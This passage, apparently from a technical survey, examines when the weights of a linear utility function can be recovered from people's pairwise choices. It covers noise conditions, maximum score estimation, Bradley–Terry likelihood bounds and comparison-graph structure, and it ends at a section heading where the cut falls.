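Low correlation is not enough to recover the weights, even with unlimited random pairs. Plan and Vershynin give an example in which each entry of Δ is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. This distribution has mean zero and the identity as its covariance matrix. The weights (1, 0, …, 0) and (1, ½, 0, …, 0) are 26.6 degrees apart, but they give the same answer to every pair because no pair falls in the wedge between them. Answers to such pairs would show only that size matters more than quiet to the flat-hunter.

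Finer scales narrow the range of possible weights but still leave a range. If size and quiet are whole-number ratings from 0 to 4, the nearest ties to the flat-hunter's weights come from the differences (1, −2) and (1, −3). From unlimited error-free answers, we can then learn only that the weight on size is between 0.667 and 0.75.

Discarding close calls also creates a gap between predicting preferences and recovering weights. If a researcher drops every pair whose true margin is below 0.05, any weights within an ℓ1 distance of 0.05 of the true ones predict all the remaining pairs correctly. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) notes that much earlier work on learning halfspaces with corrupted data relied on a density spread over all directions, and that this condition fails for its own distributions, which keep a margin around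 the boundary.

A learner can check for some of these problems before asking any questions, because it can see the difference vectors without the answers. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) gives a test that takes a set of points and one weight vector. If the points pass, then for any other weight vector, the share of points on which the two vectors disagree is close to the angle between the vectors divided by π. A large enough set of Gaussian points with equal variance in all directions passes with high probability, and the number of points needed is polynomial in the number of attributes.

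### Test pairs from another distribution

Training on pairs that differ much more in some directions than in others does the most harm when the learner has to predict pairs whose differences are spread differently. The learner that wrongly gave quiet the same weight as size was wrong on 0.32% of pairs when differences in quiet had a standard deviation of 0.01. If new flats vary as much in quiet as in size, its error rate rises to 25%.

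Evenly spread training pairs give some protection, because fitting them requires nearly correct weights. But the new pairs could all be near ties for the person, and then even a tiny angle between the estimated and true weights can cause many errors. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner inspect the new pairs, without answers, and decline to make predictions. Their learner first uses the training answers to recover the weights up to a small angle. It then checks whether any weights within that angle of its estimate could disagree with the estimate on more than a small share of the new pairs. If so, it rejects the new pairs; otherwise, its error on them is guaranteed to be low, whatever distribution they come from. The check must also pass, with high probability, when the new pairs come from the same distribution as the training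 pairs.

When the training pairs follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, the method runs in time polynomial in the number of attributes and 1/ε. Klivans and colleagues show that recovering the parameters this way can require exponentially many examples when the hyperplane need not pass through the origin. This difficulty doesn't arise in utility comparisons, because two identical options always tie and the hyperplane therefore passes through the origin.

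With two attributes, the check is to count the new pairs that are in doubt. Suppose the training answers place the flat-hunter's weight on size between 0.682 and 0.718. A new pair is in doubt only if some weight in that range makes the two flats tie. A against B is not in doubt, because those flats tie at a weight of 0.545. If the new flats have independent, uniformly distributed attributes, 1.9% of new pairs are in doubt, so the learner's error on new pairs is at most 1.9%. If the training pairs had hardly varied in quiet and had left a range from 0.22 to 1.00, 41% of the new pairs would be in doubt, including A against B, and a learner required to keep its error below 5% would have to reject them.

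## Noisy answers when the form of the noise is unknown

If a person sometimes picks the worse option, the learner can try to predict either the person's next answer or the true preference behind it. Without noise, the two targets are the same. With noise, the same weights are still best for both, because the person picks the better option more than half the time. However, the penalty for a mistake differs between the two targets.

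Suppose a person prefers flat A to flat B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a learner that predicts A gets the person's next answer wrong 46% of the time, and one that predicts B gets it wrong 54% of the time. Predicting B instead of A therefore raises the error rate on the next answer by 8.5 percentage points (before rounding), but raises e1, which compares predictions with the true preference, by 100 points.

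Ge and colleagues point out that e1 makes learning from noisy answers a problem of "distributional shift", because the training answers contain errors and the target does not. *CleanRM* (2026) draws the same distinction for reward models, between risk measured against true preferences and risk measured against recorded feedback. It argues that minimising the risk against recorded feedback makes a model memorise the errors wherever they are frequent.

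### Near ties

Ge and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that linear utility functions are not efficiently learnable under e1 if the noise law F is continuous at zero, as the logistic and Gaussian laws are. Continuity means that the person's answers approach coin flips as the margin shrinks. For a target error ε, they choose a pair so close that the chance of a wrong answer is within t₀ = e^(−1/ε) of 1/2, and a distribution that produces only this pair. They say that learning then takes on the order of 1/t₀ answers, or about 22,000 for ε = 0.1, but detecting a bias of t₀ in a coin takes on the order of 1/t₀² flips, or about 500 million.

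However, t₀ can be chosen independently of ε in this argument, so a stronger conclusion follows. Suppose one person has weights (0.7, 0.3) and another has (0.3, 0.7). If every pair has Δ = (c, −c), the first person prefers the first flat by 0.4c and the second person prefers the other flat by the same amount. For any fixed number of answers, the two people's answers become indistinguishable as c shrinks. Any learner must then be wrong nearly half the time about at least one of them, and a wrong guess gives an e1 of 100%. With a million answers, c = 0.0001 and logistic noise, the majority answer is right only 50.8% of the time. No finite number of answers is enough for every distribution, so the class is not learnable under e1, even inefficiently.

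Coarser attributes don't help, because the weights alone can create a near tie. For someone with weights (0.5001, 0.4999), the utility margin between two flats whose attributes differ by (0.5, −0.5) is only 0.0001.

A noise law with a jump at zero would avoid the problem. If the person erred at most 40% of the time however close the options were, the majority answer over about 65 repetitions of any question would be right with 95% probability. Learning theorists call this bounded, or Massart, noise. It assumes the person can sense arbitrarily small differences in utility, which is hard to believe when the choice is between flats.

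### Whether the true order is worth knowing

When answers were error-free, one answer about the pair Δ = (0.3, −0.6), which has a margin of 0.03, ruled out two thirds of the possible weights. Under logistic noise, the person answers correctly 50.75% of the time, and the question must be repeated about 12,000 times for the majority answer to be right with 95% probability. The number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of the margin, so comparing A with B takes only about 370. After 12,000 answers, the learner knows which of two flats is better when they differ by 0.03, on a scale where the best and worst conceivable flats differ by 1.

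This casts doubt on e1 as a target for prediction. Ordering that pair wrongly raises the error on the next answer by only 1.5 percentage points. It is also possible to learn to predict the next answer under every distribution. By a standard result in learning theory, the weights that match the most answers come within ε of the lowest possible error after on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε² comparisons.

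Under the logistic law, predicting the next answer well also limits how much utility a person loses by following the learned weights. Misordering a pair with margin μ raises the error on the next answer by tanh(μ/2), which is at least 0.46μ for margins up to 1. So if the weights' error is within ε of the lowest possible, a person who follows them on new pairs with margins in this range loses at most 2.2ε of utility per pair on average. Theorem 2 relies on the pairs where misordering loses the least utility.

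This defence of the next answer as a target assumes that the noise is small compared with the differences in utility that matter. If people answer carelessly and the noise is ten times as large, a pair with a margin of 0.3 gets 50.75% correct answers and needs 12,000 repetitions. A margin of 0.3 is a lot of utility to lose, but getting the pair wrong lowers a learner's expected accuracy on its next answer by only 1.5 percentage points. Near ties also matter to anyone who wants the weights, because only near ties can distinguish two similar sets of weights.

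### Limiting the share of near ties

Ge and colleagues restore learnability under e1 by limiting how common near ties can be. Let η(Δ) = F(−|w*·Δ|) be the probability of a wrong answer. The Tsybakov noise condition, with parameters A > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1, requires for every t between 0 and 1/2 that

Pr[η(Δ) ≥ 1/2 − t] ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)).

The share of pairs whose answer probabilities are within t of 1/2 must fall towards zero as t does. With α = 1/2, it must fall at least in proportion to t, and with a larger α it must fall faster.

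The differences must also follow a well-behaved distribution. Every projection onto three dimensions must have a density of at least L within a distance R of the origin and at most U everywhere. Along any single direction, the probability of an absolute value above t must be at most exp(1 − t/β). Isotropic log-concave distributions meet these conditions with universal constants. Many other distributions also meet the conditions, which don't require a specific formula for the density.

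Theorem 3, which Ge and colleagues take from work by Diakonikolas and co-authors, covers isotropic distributions that meet both conditions. An algorithm brings e1 down to ε with probability 1 − δ from

N = β⁴ (mUA/(RLε))^(O(1/α)) · log(1/δ)

comparisons, in time polynomial in N and m. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this problem. They note that 1/α has to appear in the exponent, because every algorithm needs a number of examples polynomial in m and 1/ε^(1/α).

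The algorithm uses a test that wrong weights fail, without estimating the form of the noise. Each answer y is +1 if the person picks the first option and −1 otherwise. For the true weights w*, the average of y(w*·Δ) is non-negative over any selection of pairs, because the better option wins more than half the time. For wrong weights w, some selection makes the average of y(w·Δ) negative. For example, equal weights give A against B a margin of −0.05, but the person picks A 54% of the time, so the average over repetitions of this pair is −0.004. The ideal selection is the wedge of pairs for which the candidate and true weights rank the two options differently. Since the true weights are unknown, the algorithm searches for a negative average in a simpler region, a slice of a thin band beside the candidate's hyperplane. It then uses the failure to correct the candidate.

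Diakonikolas and colleagues observe that, under the Tsybakov condition, finding an efficient algorithm that gets within any chosen ε of the lowest possible error on noisy answers is equivalent to finding one that recovers the true order to any chosen accuracy. Getting within a constant factor of the lowest error is a much weaker guarantee. If the lowest possible error is 30%, a guarantee of at most twice that allows an error of 60%, which is worse than random guessing.

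### Checking the condition for standard noise laws

Theorem 4 states that linear utilities are efficiently learnable under e1 if the pairs follow a well-behaved isotropic distribution and a polynomial bounds the inverse of F. Propositions 5 and 6 are meant to show that logistic and Gaussian noise meet the second condition. The argument has two errors, but both can be fixed.

The first concerns the probability that a margin is within h of zero. The proof's bound includes the term exp(1 − h/β), which rises to 2.7 as h shrinks, but the bound must go to zero. The term comes from pairs that fall outside a box of width proportional to h. If the box's width is instead proportional to log(1/h), the bound becomes a constant times h·log²(1/h), which is enough for the Tsybakov condition with any α below 1/2. If the density of the margin is at most D near zero, the probability is at most 2Dh, and the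 condition holds with α = 1/2.

The second error is in Propositions 5 and 6, which give a lower bound where the proof needs an upper bound. Under the logistic law, an answer's probability is within t of 1/2 exactly when the margin is at most |F⁻¹(1/2 − t)| = 2 artanh(2t) in size, so the proof needs an upper bound on this quantity. Proposition 5 bounds F⁻¹(x) from above by its tangent, 4x − 2. Both are negative for x below 1/2, so this shows only that the absolute value is at least 4t. A correct upper bound is 4.4t for t up to 1/4, because 2 artanh(2t) is convex, starts at 0 and reaches 1.10 at t = 1/4. For larger t the condition holds automatically if A is at least 4, because no probability exceeds 1. For standard Gaussian noise, which Proposition 6 covers, the corresponding bound is 2.7t.

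For the flat-hunter, suppose all attributes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The density of the margin is then at most 1.22, and the condition holds with α = 1/2 and A = 10.8. About 10% of pairs get a wrong answer at least 49% of the time, and about 1% do so at least 49.9% of the time. (To apply Theorem 3 here, one must first rescale the differences to have a variance of 1.)

### Maximum score estimation

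A well-behaved distribution puts some probability in every wedge between two hyperplanes, so an algorithm that reduces e1 also finds the direction of the weights. Economists came to the same problem by asking how to recover the weights without assuming a form for the noise. Manski (1975), in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, proposed choosing the weights that agree with the most answers. The answers don't determine the overall scale of the weights, so the method fixes their length at 1.

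The main assumption is that the noise in each comparison has a median of zero, so the better option wins more than half the time. The noise can otherwise vary from pair to pair in any way. For example, the flat-hunter might judge small flats carefully and large ones carelessly. Ge and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the noise in every comparison follows the same distribution.

With two attributes, the estimate is easy to compute. The two options in each pair that involves a trade-off tie at one weight on size, such as 0.545 for A against B, and the number of matched answers changes only at those weights. The learner sorts these weights, counts the matches in each interval between them and returns the middle of the best interval. With more attributes, the number of matches is still a step function, with no slope to guide a search. Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics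 of Maximum Score Estimation*, search along one circle of directions after another. When the number of matches stops rising, they continue from the best weights so far along new, randomly drawn directions, and they warn that the result may not be the true maximum.

The data identify the direction of the weights only if every other direction would misorder some pairs that actually occur. Manski (1985), in *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response*, gave a sufficient condition, which is that the differences do not all lie in a proper subspace and at least one attribute has a positive density over the whole real line. Rent could be that attribute if it varied without limit. However much better one flat is on everything else, some difference in rent would make the two nearly tie, and the person's answers to pairs on either side of the tie would show how they trade rent off against the rest.

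Attributes confined to a range from 0 to 1 fail this condition, but they don't need to meet it. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a positive density in some neighbourhood of the origin is enough to tell any two directions apart when the utility function has no constant term. Every wedge starts at the origin, so it contains some of those pairs. But a pair near the origin consists of two nearly identical flats, and under the usual noise laws the answer is close to a coin flip, so identification is little guide to how many answers the learner needs.

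If attributes take only a few values, even unlimited answers may leave a range of weights possible. For the flat-hunter with ratings from 0 to 4, error-free answers could only place the weight on size between 0.667 and 0.75. Unlimited noisy answers reveal the majority choice for each pair, which gives the same range. *Binary choice models with discrete regressors* derives the tightest possible bounds for such cases. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2023), in *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, find that maximum score may not attain these bounds, because it can converge to a larger set of weights than the data allow. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) adds that no finite sample can satisfy the support conditions, since it contains only finitely many distinct pairs.

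### The cube-root rate

Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, proved that the error of the maximum score estimator shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016) lists the conditions, including a smooth, bounded density for the differences and a continuous density for their directions.

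A rough calculation explains the rate. A candidate at a small angle θ from the true weights disagrees with them on a share of pairs of order θ. The margins of those pairs are also of order θ, so the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half only by order θ. Over n comparisons, the true weights are therefore expected to match about nθ² more answers than the candidate. About nθ answers affect this lead, so chance shifts it by about √(nθ). The lead is distinguishable from chance only if nθ² exceeds √(nθ), which requires θ to be larger than n^(−1/3).

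When answers are error-free, the true weights are correct on every pair where they and another set of weights predict different answers. They therefore predict nθ more answers correctly, and the error shrinks as 1/n. A learner that knows the distribution of the noise can also do better than n^(−1/3), because it can use how often each answer occurs as well as which is more common. Its error shrinks as 1/√n if the pairs vary in all directions.

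Manski and Thompson's simulations had already shown signs of the unusual rate. With two parameters and samples of 50 to 400, the standard deviation of the estimate shrank roughly as n^(−0.36) to n^(−0.40) in four of their six settings. In another setting, where the probability of each answer jumped at zero margin, it shrank as 1/n. This fits the calculation above, because with a jump the answers on disputed pairs favour the true order by a fixed amount.

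Manski and Thompson also compared maximum score with a logistic model fitted by maximum likelihood. When the noise had the same spread for all observations, the root mean square error of maximum score was 1.2 to 2 times that of the logistic fit. When the spread varied strongly, the logistic fit did worse, with up to 9.4 times the error of maximum score. In one case its bias was large enough to give an attribute a negative weight when the true weight was positive. They advise fitting both and distrusting the logistic result if the two differ markedly.

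Confidence intervals for maximum score estimates are hard to construct. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) explains that the distribution of the estimate depends on the noise exactly at the true hyperplane, and that the usual bootstrap, which re-estimates the weights on resampled data, can behave erratically.

Liu and colleagues recover the 1/√n rate by replacing the step function with a smooth one. Their proof also assumes, among other things, that the differences have an elliptically symmetric distribution and that the answer probability depends only on the margin. In their simulations with Gaussian differences, increasing the number of observations from 250 to 1,000 reduced the typical error of maximum score from 21 degrees to 14, and that of the smooth version based on the logistic function from 12 degrees to 6. This comparison favours the logistic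 version because the simulated noise was also logistic.

### One unknown noise law for all pairs

The learner can assume that the same increasing but unknown function F turns every margin into an answer probability. This assumption is weaker than assuming a particular noise law but stronger than letting the noise differ freely between pairs. Under it, how often the person gives each answer gives information about the weights, even when one option is better on every attribute.

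Suppose the flat-hunter repeatedly judges a pair with Δ = (0.3, 0.1) and another with Δ = (0.1, 0.3). The first flat is better on both attributes in each pair, so the majority answers give no information about the weights. The margins are 0.24 and 0.16, and under logistic noise the person picks the better flat 56% of the time in the first pair and 54% in the second. A learner that doesn't know F can still infer that the first margin is larger, and so that size matters more than quiet. It needs about 3,400 answers on each pair to establish this with 95% confidence.

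Han's 1987 estimator uses such comparisons between pairs. It chooses the weights whose margins best separate the pairs in which the person picked the first option from those in which the person picked the second. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, notes that the estimator's error shrinks as 1/√n when the weights are identifiable, and adapts the idea to language models. There, the developer wants a policy, the rule by which the model produces replies, that stays close to the original model. The best policy under this constraint doesn't change if the reward function is multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a different amount for each prompt. Kallus therefore learns the policy directly, without requiring the parameters of the reward function to be identifiable.

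In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus gradually moved the true noise distribution away from the logistic. As the distribution moved further away, direct preference optimisation, a common training method that assumes logistic noise, produced policies with lower and lower true reward. A method that estimated the noise distribution along with the policy did best throughout.

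## Noisy answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model

When the learner knows the noise law, it can tell from how often a person picks an option which option is better and by how much. The weights can therefore be easier to recover from noisy answers than from error-free ones, although Ge and colleagues describe the belief that noise makes learning harder as a common intuition.

Suppose one flat is larger than another by 0.8 and quieter by 0.2. Error-free answers would give no information about the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with weights (0.7, 0.3) has a margin of 0.62 and picks the better flat 65.0% of the time. A person with weights (0.3, 0.7) has a margin of 0.38 and picks it 59.4% of the time. About 800 answers are enough to tell the two people apart with 95% probability.

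### From frequencies to weights

If a person picks the first option with frequency f, the logistic law gives a margin of log(f/(1 − f)). With weights that sum to 1, the margin of the pair above is 0.2 + 0.6w₁, so a frequency of 65.0% corresponds to a weight on size of 0.7. The standard error of this estimate falls to 0.05 after about 4,900 answers. Random pairs of flats with independent, uniform attributes require about the same number. Trade-offs can still reduce the number a lot. If one flat is larger by 1 and the other is quieter by 1, about 420 answers are enough.

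*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) compares choices with numerical ratings that have the same kind of noise, and finds that the error shrinks at the same rate for both, apart from constant factors. For near ties with Gaussian noise, one choice carries 2/π (about 64%) as much information about the margin as a noisy numerical report of it.

Each pair gives one linear equation in the weights. If the weights don't have to sum to 1, the learner needs m pairs with linearly independent difference vectors. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, prove a general version of this condition that also covers weights with known linear constraints, such as a fixed sum.

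Requiring the weights to sum to 1 can determine a weight that the answers give no information about. Suppose all flats are equally quiet and the person chooses between two that differ by 0.5 in size. With a weight of 0.7 on size, the person picks the larger one 58.7% of the time. A learner that knows the noise law infers the 0.7 and then, because the weights sum to 1, a weight of 0.3 on quiet. But a person with weights (0.7, 0.9) would choose the larger flat just as often. The estimate for quiet comes entirely from the normalisation and the assumed amount of noise. Choices alone don't determine the scale of utility, so Li and Xu fix the noise scale in advance. A learner that assumes the wrong noise law can therefore get the weights wrong.

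### The maximum likelihood bound

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error for any number of attributes. Their learner uses maximum likelihood, which means that it chooses the weights under which the observed answers are most probable. Let yᵢ be 1 if the person picks the first option of pair i and 0 otherwise. The learner minimises the loss

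ℓ(w) = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log F(w·Δᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log F(−w·Δᵢ)]

over all weights of length at most B. No option's attribute vector is longer than L.

The proof starts with the convexity of the loss. For the logistic law, the second derivative of each term with respect to the margin z is F(z)(1 − F(z)) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), whichever answer the person gave. It is 1/4 at a tie and falls as the margin grows. A difference vector has length at most 2L, so no margin exceeds 2LB, and the second derivative is at least

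γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

Let v = ŵ − w* be the error in the weights. Moving from w* to ŵ changes the margin of pair i by v·Δᵢ, so Taylor's theorem gives

ℓ(ŵ) ≥ ℓ(w*) + ∇ℓ(w*)·v + (γ/2)·(1/n) Σ (v·Δᵢ)².

The average in the last term is the square of the covariance seminorm, ‖v‖_Σ² = vᵀΣv, where Σ = (1/n) Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ is the covariance matrix of the compared differences. Because ŵ minimises the loss, ℓ(ŵ) is at most ℓ(w*). The inequality therefore becomes

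(γ/2)‖v‖_Σ² ≤ −∇ℓ(w*)·v.

So the error can be large only if the gradient at the true weights is large. That gradient is −(1/n) Σ rᵢΔᵢ, where the residual rᵢ = yᵢ − F(w*·Δᵢ) is the answer minus its expected value. The residuals are independent, have mean zero and are at most 1 in size. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore (1/n) Σ rᵢ(v·Δᵢ), which measures how well the change v in the weights fits the noise in the answers.

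A change in the weights can fit only a small part of that noise. The n changes in margin form a vector that lies in a subspace of at most m dimensions, because v has only m entries. The projection of the n residuals onto this subspace has an expected squared length of at most m/4, however large n is. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a constant times m + log(1/δ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is then at most a constant times ‖v‖_Σ·√((m + log(1/δ))/n). Dividing both sides by ‖v‖_Σ and by γ/2 gives

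‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((m + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

For a fixed γ, the error shrinks as 1/√n. In the lemma itself (Lemma 3.1), Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ to make it invertible. This adds a λB² term under the square root.

Zhu and colleagues extend the result to people who rank several options at once. The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human rankings, split each ranking into pairs and treated the pairs as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method also converges, though using the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient with large samples. For utility functions that are not linear in their parameters, their bound has a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

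### What the covariance seminorm measures

The squared seminorm is the mean squared error of the learned margins on the compared pairs. If the seminorm is 0.05, the learned margins are typically off by about 0.05. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so the root mean square error of the predicted probabilities is at most 0.0125. The bound of Zhu and colleagues therefore limits prediction error, and it holds even if the learner asks about A against B every time. Without the constraint that the weights sum to 1, those answers determine only the combination 0.5w₁ − 0.6w₂, but that is all the learner needs to predict further answers about this pair.

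The bound also limits the utility lost by following the learned weights on the compared pairs. If the learned weights order a pair wrongly, the utility lost is the size of the true margin, and the learned margin must be off by at least that much. The average loss per pair is therefore at most the seminorm. This doesn't give a useful bound on e1, because many pairs may be near ties. It also doesn't limit the loss for a learner that picks the single best option from a large set.

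To get a bound on the weights, the learner must know how much the pairs varied in every direction. If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, then ‖v‖_Σ² is at least λ_min times the squared ℓ2 distance, so

‖ŵ − w*‖₂² ≤ ‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ²/λ_min.

Ge and colleagues use this conversion to show that recovery is efficient under the Bradley–Terry model when λ_min has a positive lower bound. Some such condition on the distribution of pairs is necessary for the weights to be learnable, even when the noise law is known. As with e1, if all the pairs are nearly identical flats, no fixed number of answers is enough to tell different weights apart.

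A small eigenvalue can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the weights don't have to sum to 1 and the differences are Gaussian and uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1 for size. If the standard deviation for quiet is also 1, the learner needs about 1,900 comparisons to estimate the flat-hunter's weight on quiet with a standard error of 0.05. If the standard deviation for quiet is 0.01, it needs about 18 million, or nearly 10,000 times as many. Without noise, the same reduction in spread multiplied the number of comparisons by only about 80, because the error in that case shrinks as 1/n.

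Dividing by the smallest eigenvalue can overstate the error, because it treats all of the error as lying in the worst direction. Suppose there are ten attributes, nine with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 0.01. Dividing by the smallest eigenvalue gives a squared error proportional to 10/0.01 = 1,000. But each direction contributes in proportion to the inverse of its own eigenvalue, so the total is only 9 + 100 = 109. Li and Xu prove that, with enough answers, maximum likelihood achieves the best possible error of this second kind, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The number of answers their result requires depends on how many directions are poorly covered, not only on the worst one.

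### Separate scores and connected comparisons

Some learners have no list of attributes and give each option its own score, as chess rating systems do for players. The scores then serve as the weights. The difference vector of a pair has a 1 for one option, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere.

The covariance matrix becomes the Laplacian of a graph with a point for each option and a line between any two options the person has compared. The squared seminorm is the average of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over the comparisons, where vᵢ is the error in option i's score. Adding the same number to every score does not change the answers, so Shah and colleagues require the scores to sum to zero.

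That is enough only if the graph is connected. If the person compares flats within the north and within the south, but never a northern flat with a southern one, the learner can add any constant to all the northern scores without changing its predictions within either district. It can therefore predict those comparisons perfectly and still be unable to predict a choice between districts. If the graph is connected, unlimited answers about each compared pair determine all the scores, as *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out.

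With a limited number of answers, the shape of the graph also matters. For d options, Shah and colleagues prove that the squared seminorm error is of order d/n for every connected graph, once n is large enough. The squared ℓ2 error is at most of order d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. So the graph hardly affects how well the learner predicts the compared pairs, but it can greatly affect how accurately the learner recovers the scores.

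If a person compares each of 100 flats only with the next one on a list, 1/λ₂ is about 2,000 times as large as when they compare all possible pairs equally often. The squared error increases much less. When the scores are nearly equal and answers are plentiful, the error depends on the sum of the inverse eigenvalues, which is about 34 times as large for the list as for all pairs. Comparing every flat with one reference flat only doubles this sum. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, errors were also lowest when the learner compared all pairs or used one reference option, and highest for a list and for two dense groups joined by a single comparison.

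Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for each pair of options separately. Their bound has one term for the graph as a whole and another that depends on the effective resistance between the two options, which is the electrical resistance between them if every compared pair were joined by a resistor. In the list of 100 flats, this resistance is 1 between neighbours and 99 between the first and last flats, so the estimated difference in score between the first and last has about 99 times the variance of the difference between neighbours.

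When options share attributes and the person's weights on them determine utility, the comparison graph may not need to be connected. In an example by Li and Xu, four options have attributes (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the person compares only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The graph has two separate parts, but the differences between the compared options' attributes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to sign. The answers therefore determine both weights, and so the result of any comparison between the parts.

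When a model has both a score for each option and weights on attributes, the weights can be impossible to recover. Suppose each flat has a score for charm as well as a known size and quietness. Raising the weight on size by 0.1 and lowering each flat's charm by 0.1 times its size does not change the predicted choices. The learner can therefore predict every answer and still be unable to separate the value of size from that of charm. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, gives a rank condition that rules this out. The condition can hold when an attribute describes the comparison rather than the option, such as which team plays at home. Even then, if there are many teams and each pair plays only a few games, the estimated home advantage has a bias comparable to its standard error. Yan derives a correction for this bias.

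### Less and less noise

The bound of Zhu and colleagues gets weaker as people answer more consistently. The constant γ is about 0.105 when LB = 1 and about 0.000045 when LB = 5. Since the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/γ², the second case takes about 5 million times as many as the first. (The lemma prints LB where the proof derives 2LB. The printed version would give 0.197 and 0.0066.)

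This explains why the bound doesn't contradict the impossibility result for error-free answers. Suppose half the pairs have Δ = (0.8, 0.2) and the other half have Δ = (0.2, 0.8). One flat is always better on both attributes, but the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 0.18, so the pairs cover all directions. With any fixed amount of noise, the bound guarantees that the learner eventually recovers the weights. As the noise disappears, γ goes to zero and the bound no longer guarantees recovery.

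An intermediate amount of noise is best for recovering the weights from such pairs. The table uses the pair (0.8, 0.2) and the people with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) again. Multiplying both people's weights by the same factor, as the table does, has the same effect as dividing the noise by that factor. The last column gives the number of answers needed to tell the two people apart with 95% probability.

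| Factor | Wrong answers, (0.7, 0.3) | Wrong answers, (0.3, 0.7) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.5% | 49.1% | 75,000 |
| 1 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 800 |
| 3 | 13.5% | 24.2% | 140 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 290 |
| 30 | under 0.000001% | 0.001% | 270,000 |

When there is a lot of noise, both people answer almost at random, and when there is very little, they make too few mistakes for the learner to compare their error rates.

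If the pairs include trade-offs of every kind, less noise helps. After 1,000 random pairs with independent, uniform attributes, the standard error of the flat-hunter's weight on size is about 0.11. If the learner knows that the weights are ten times as large, the standard error of the normalised weight is only about 0.02. The bound on the error, however, grows by a factor of about 430, because γ is the curvature of the loss at the largest possible margin, whereas the learner gets most of its information from pairs closer to a tie.

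Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give a much less pessimistic bound for models with separate scores. They use the Fisher information, which weights each compared pair by the curvature at its own margin. Suppose the scores are evenly spread from −5 to 5 and the person compares only options whose ranks differ by at most a tenth of the total. The bound of Shah and colleagues contains a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, because it allows for the largest gap between any two options, which is 10. The corresponding factor in Bong and Rinaldo's bound is e^2, or about 7.4, because the scores of compared options differ by at most about 1.

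Very consistent answers can also leave the likelihood with no finite maximum. If some weights predict every answer correctly, larger multiples of them make the observed answers more and more probable. If each option has its own score, this happens whenever one option wins all its comparisons, because its best-fitting score is infinite. Zhu et al. and Shah et al. prevent this by limiting the size of the weights in advance. Li and Xu instead prove how many answers are enough for a finite maximum to exist with high probability. They warn that if a learner keeps the weights finite by penalising large ones, the size of its estimate may depend mainly on the penalty. Such a learner may order pairs well, but its estimate is weak evidence of how consistently the person acts.

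### Noise laws other than the logistic

Ge and colleagues extend the bound to other noise laws in Theorem 7. They require some γ > 0 such that

F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) ≥ γ for all z.

Dividing the left-hand side by F(z)² gives the second derivative of −log F(z), so the condition makes the loss convex enough for the same proof to work.

However, no noise law can satisfy the condition for all z. If the second derivative of −log F were at least γ everywhere, −log F would grow without limit as z increases, but it must fall to zero because F approaches 1. For the logistic law, the left-hand side of the condition is F³(1 − F), which tends to zero as z goes to plus or minus infinity.

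Imposing the condition only on margins that can occur repairs the theorem. Margins lie between −1 and 1 in the set-up of Ge and colleagues. On that range, the left-hand side of the condition is at least 0.014 for logistic noise and 0.020 for standard Gaussian noise. Using the second derivative directly gives a larger constant for logistic noise, 0.197, and so a bound about 14 times tighter.

Another step of the proof assumes that the density F′ is always smaller than F. For standard Gaussian noise this is false at a margin of −1, where F′ is 0.24 and F is 0.16. The proof still works if F′/F has an upper bound over the possible margins, and that bound becomes part of the constant. Shah and colleagues had already stated their result this way, with a convexity condition on a bounded range and a separate constant for the steepness of F.

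Knowing the noise law helps only if either answer is possible. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, give an example with noise spread uniformly between −1 and 1. Two teams differ in merit by between 0 and 1, and an outside factor such as home advantage shifts the margin by between 2 and 5 in either direction. The outside factor then decides every game, so even a learner that knows the noise law cannot recover the difference in merit from the results. If the outside factor can take any value between −5 and 5, some games are close enough for merit to affect the result. Song and colleagues set the weight of such a factor to 1 to fix the scale, then use the factor to recover the merits when the noise law is unknown.

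## What is recovered when the noise model is wrong or too rich

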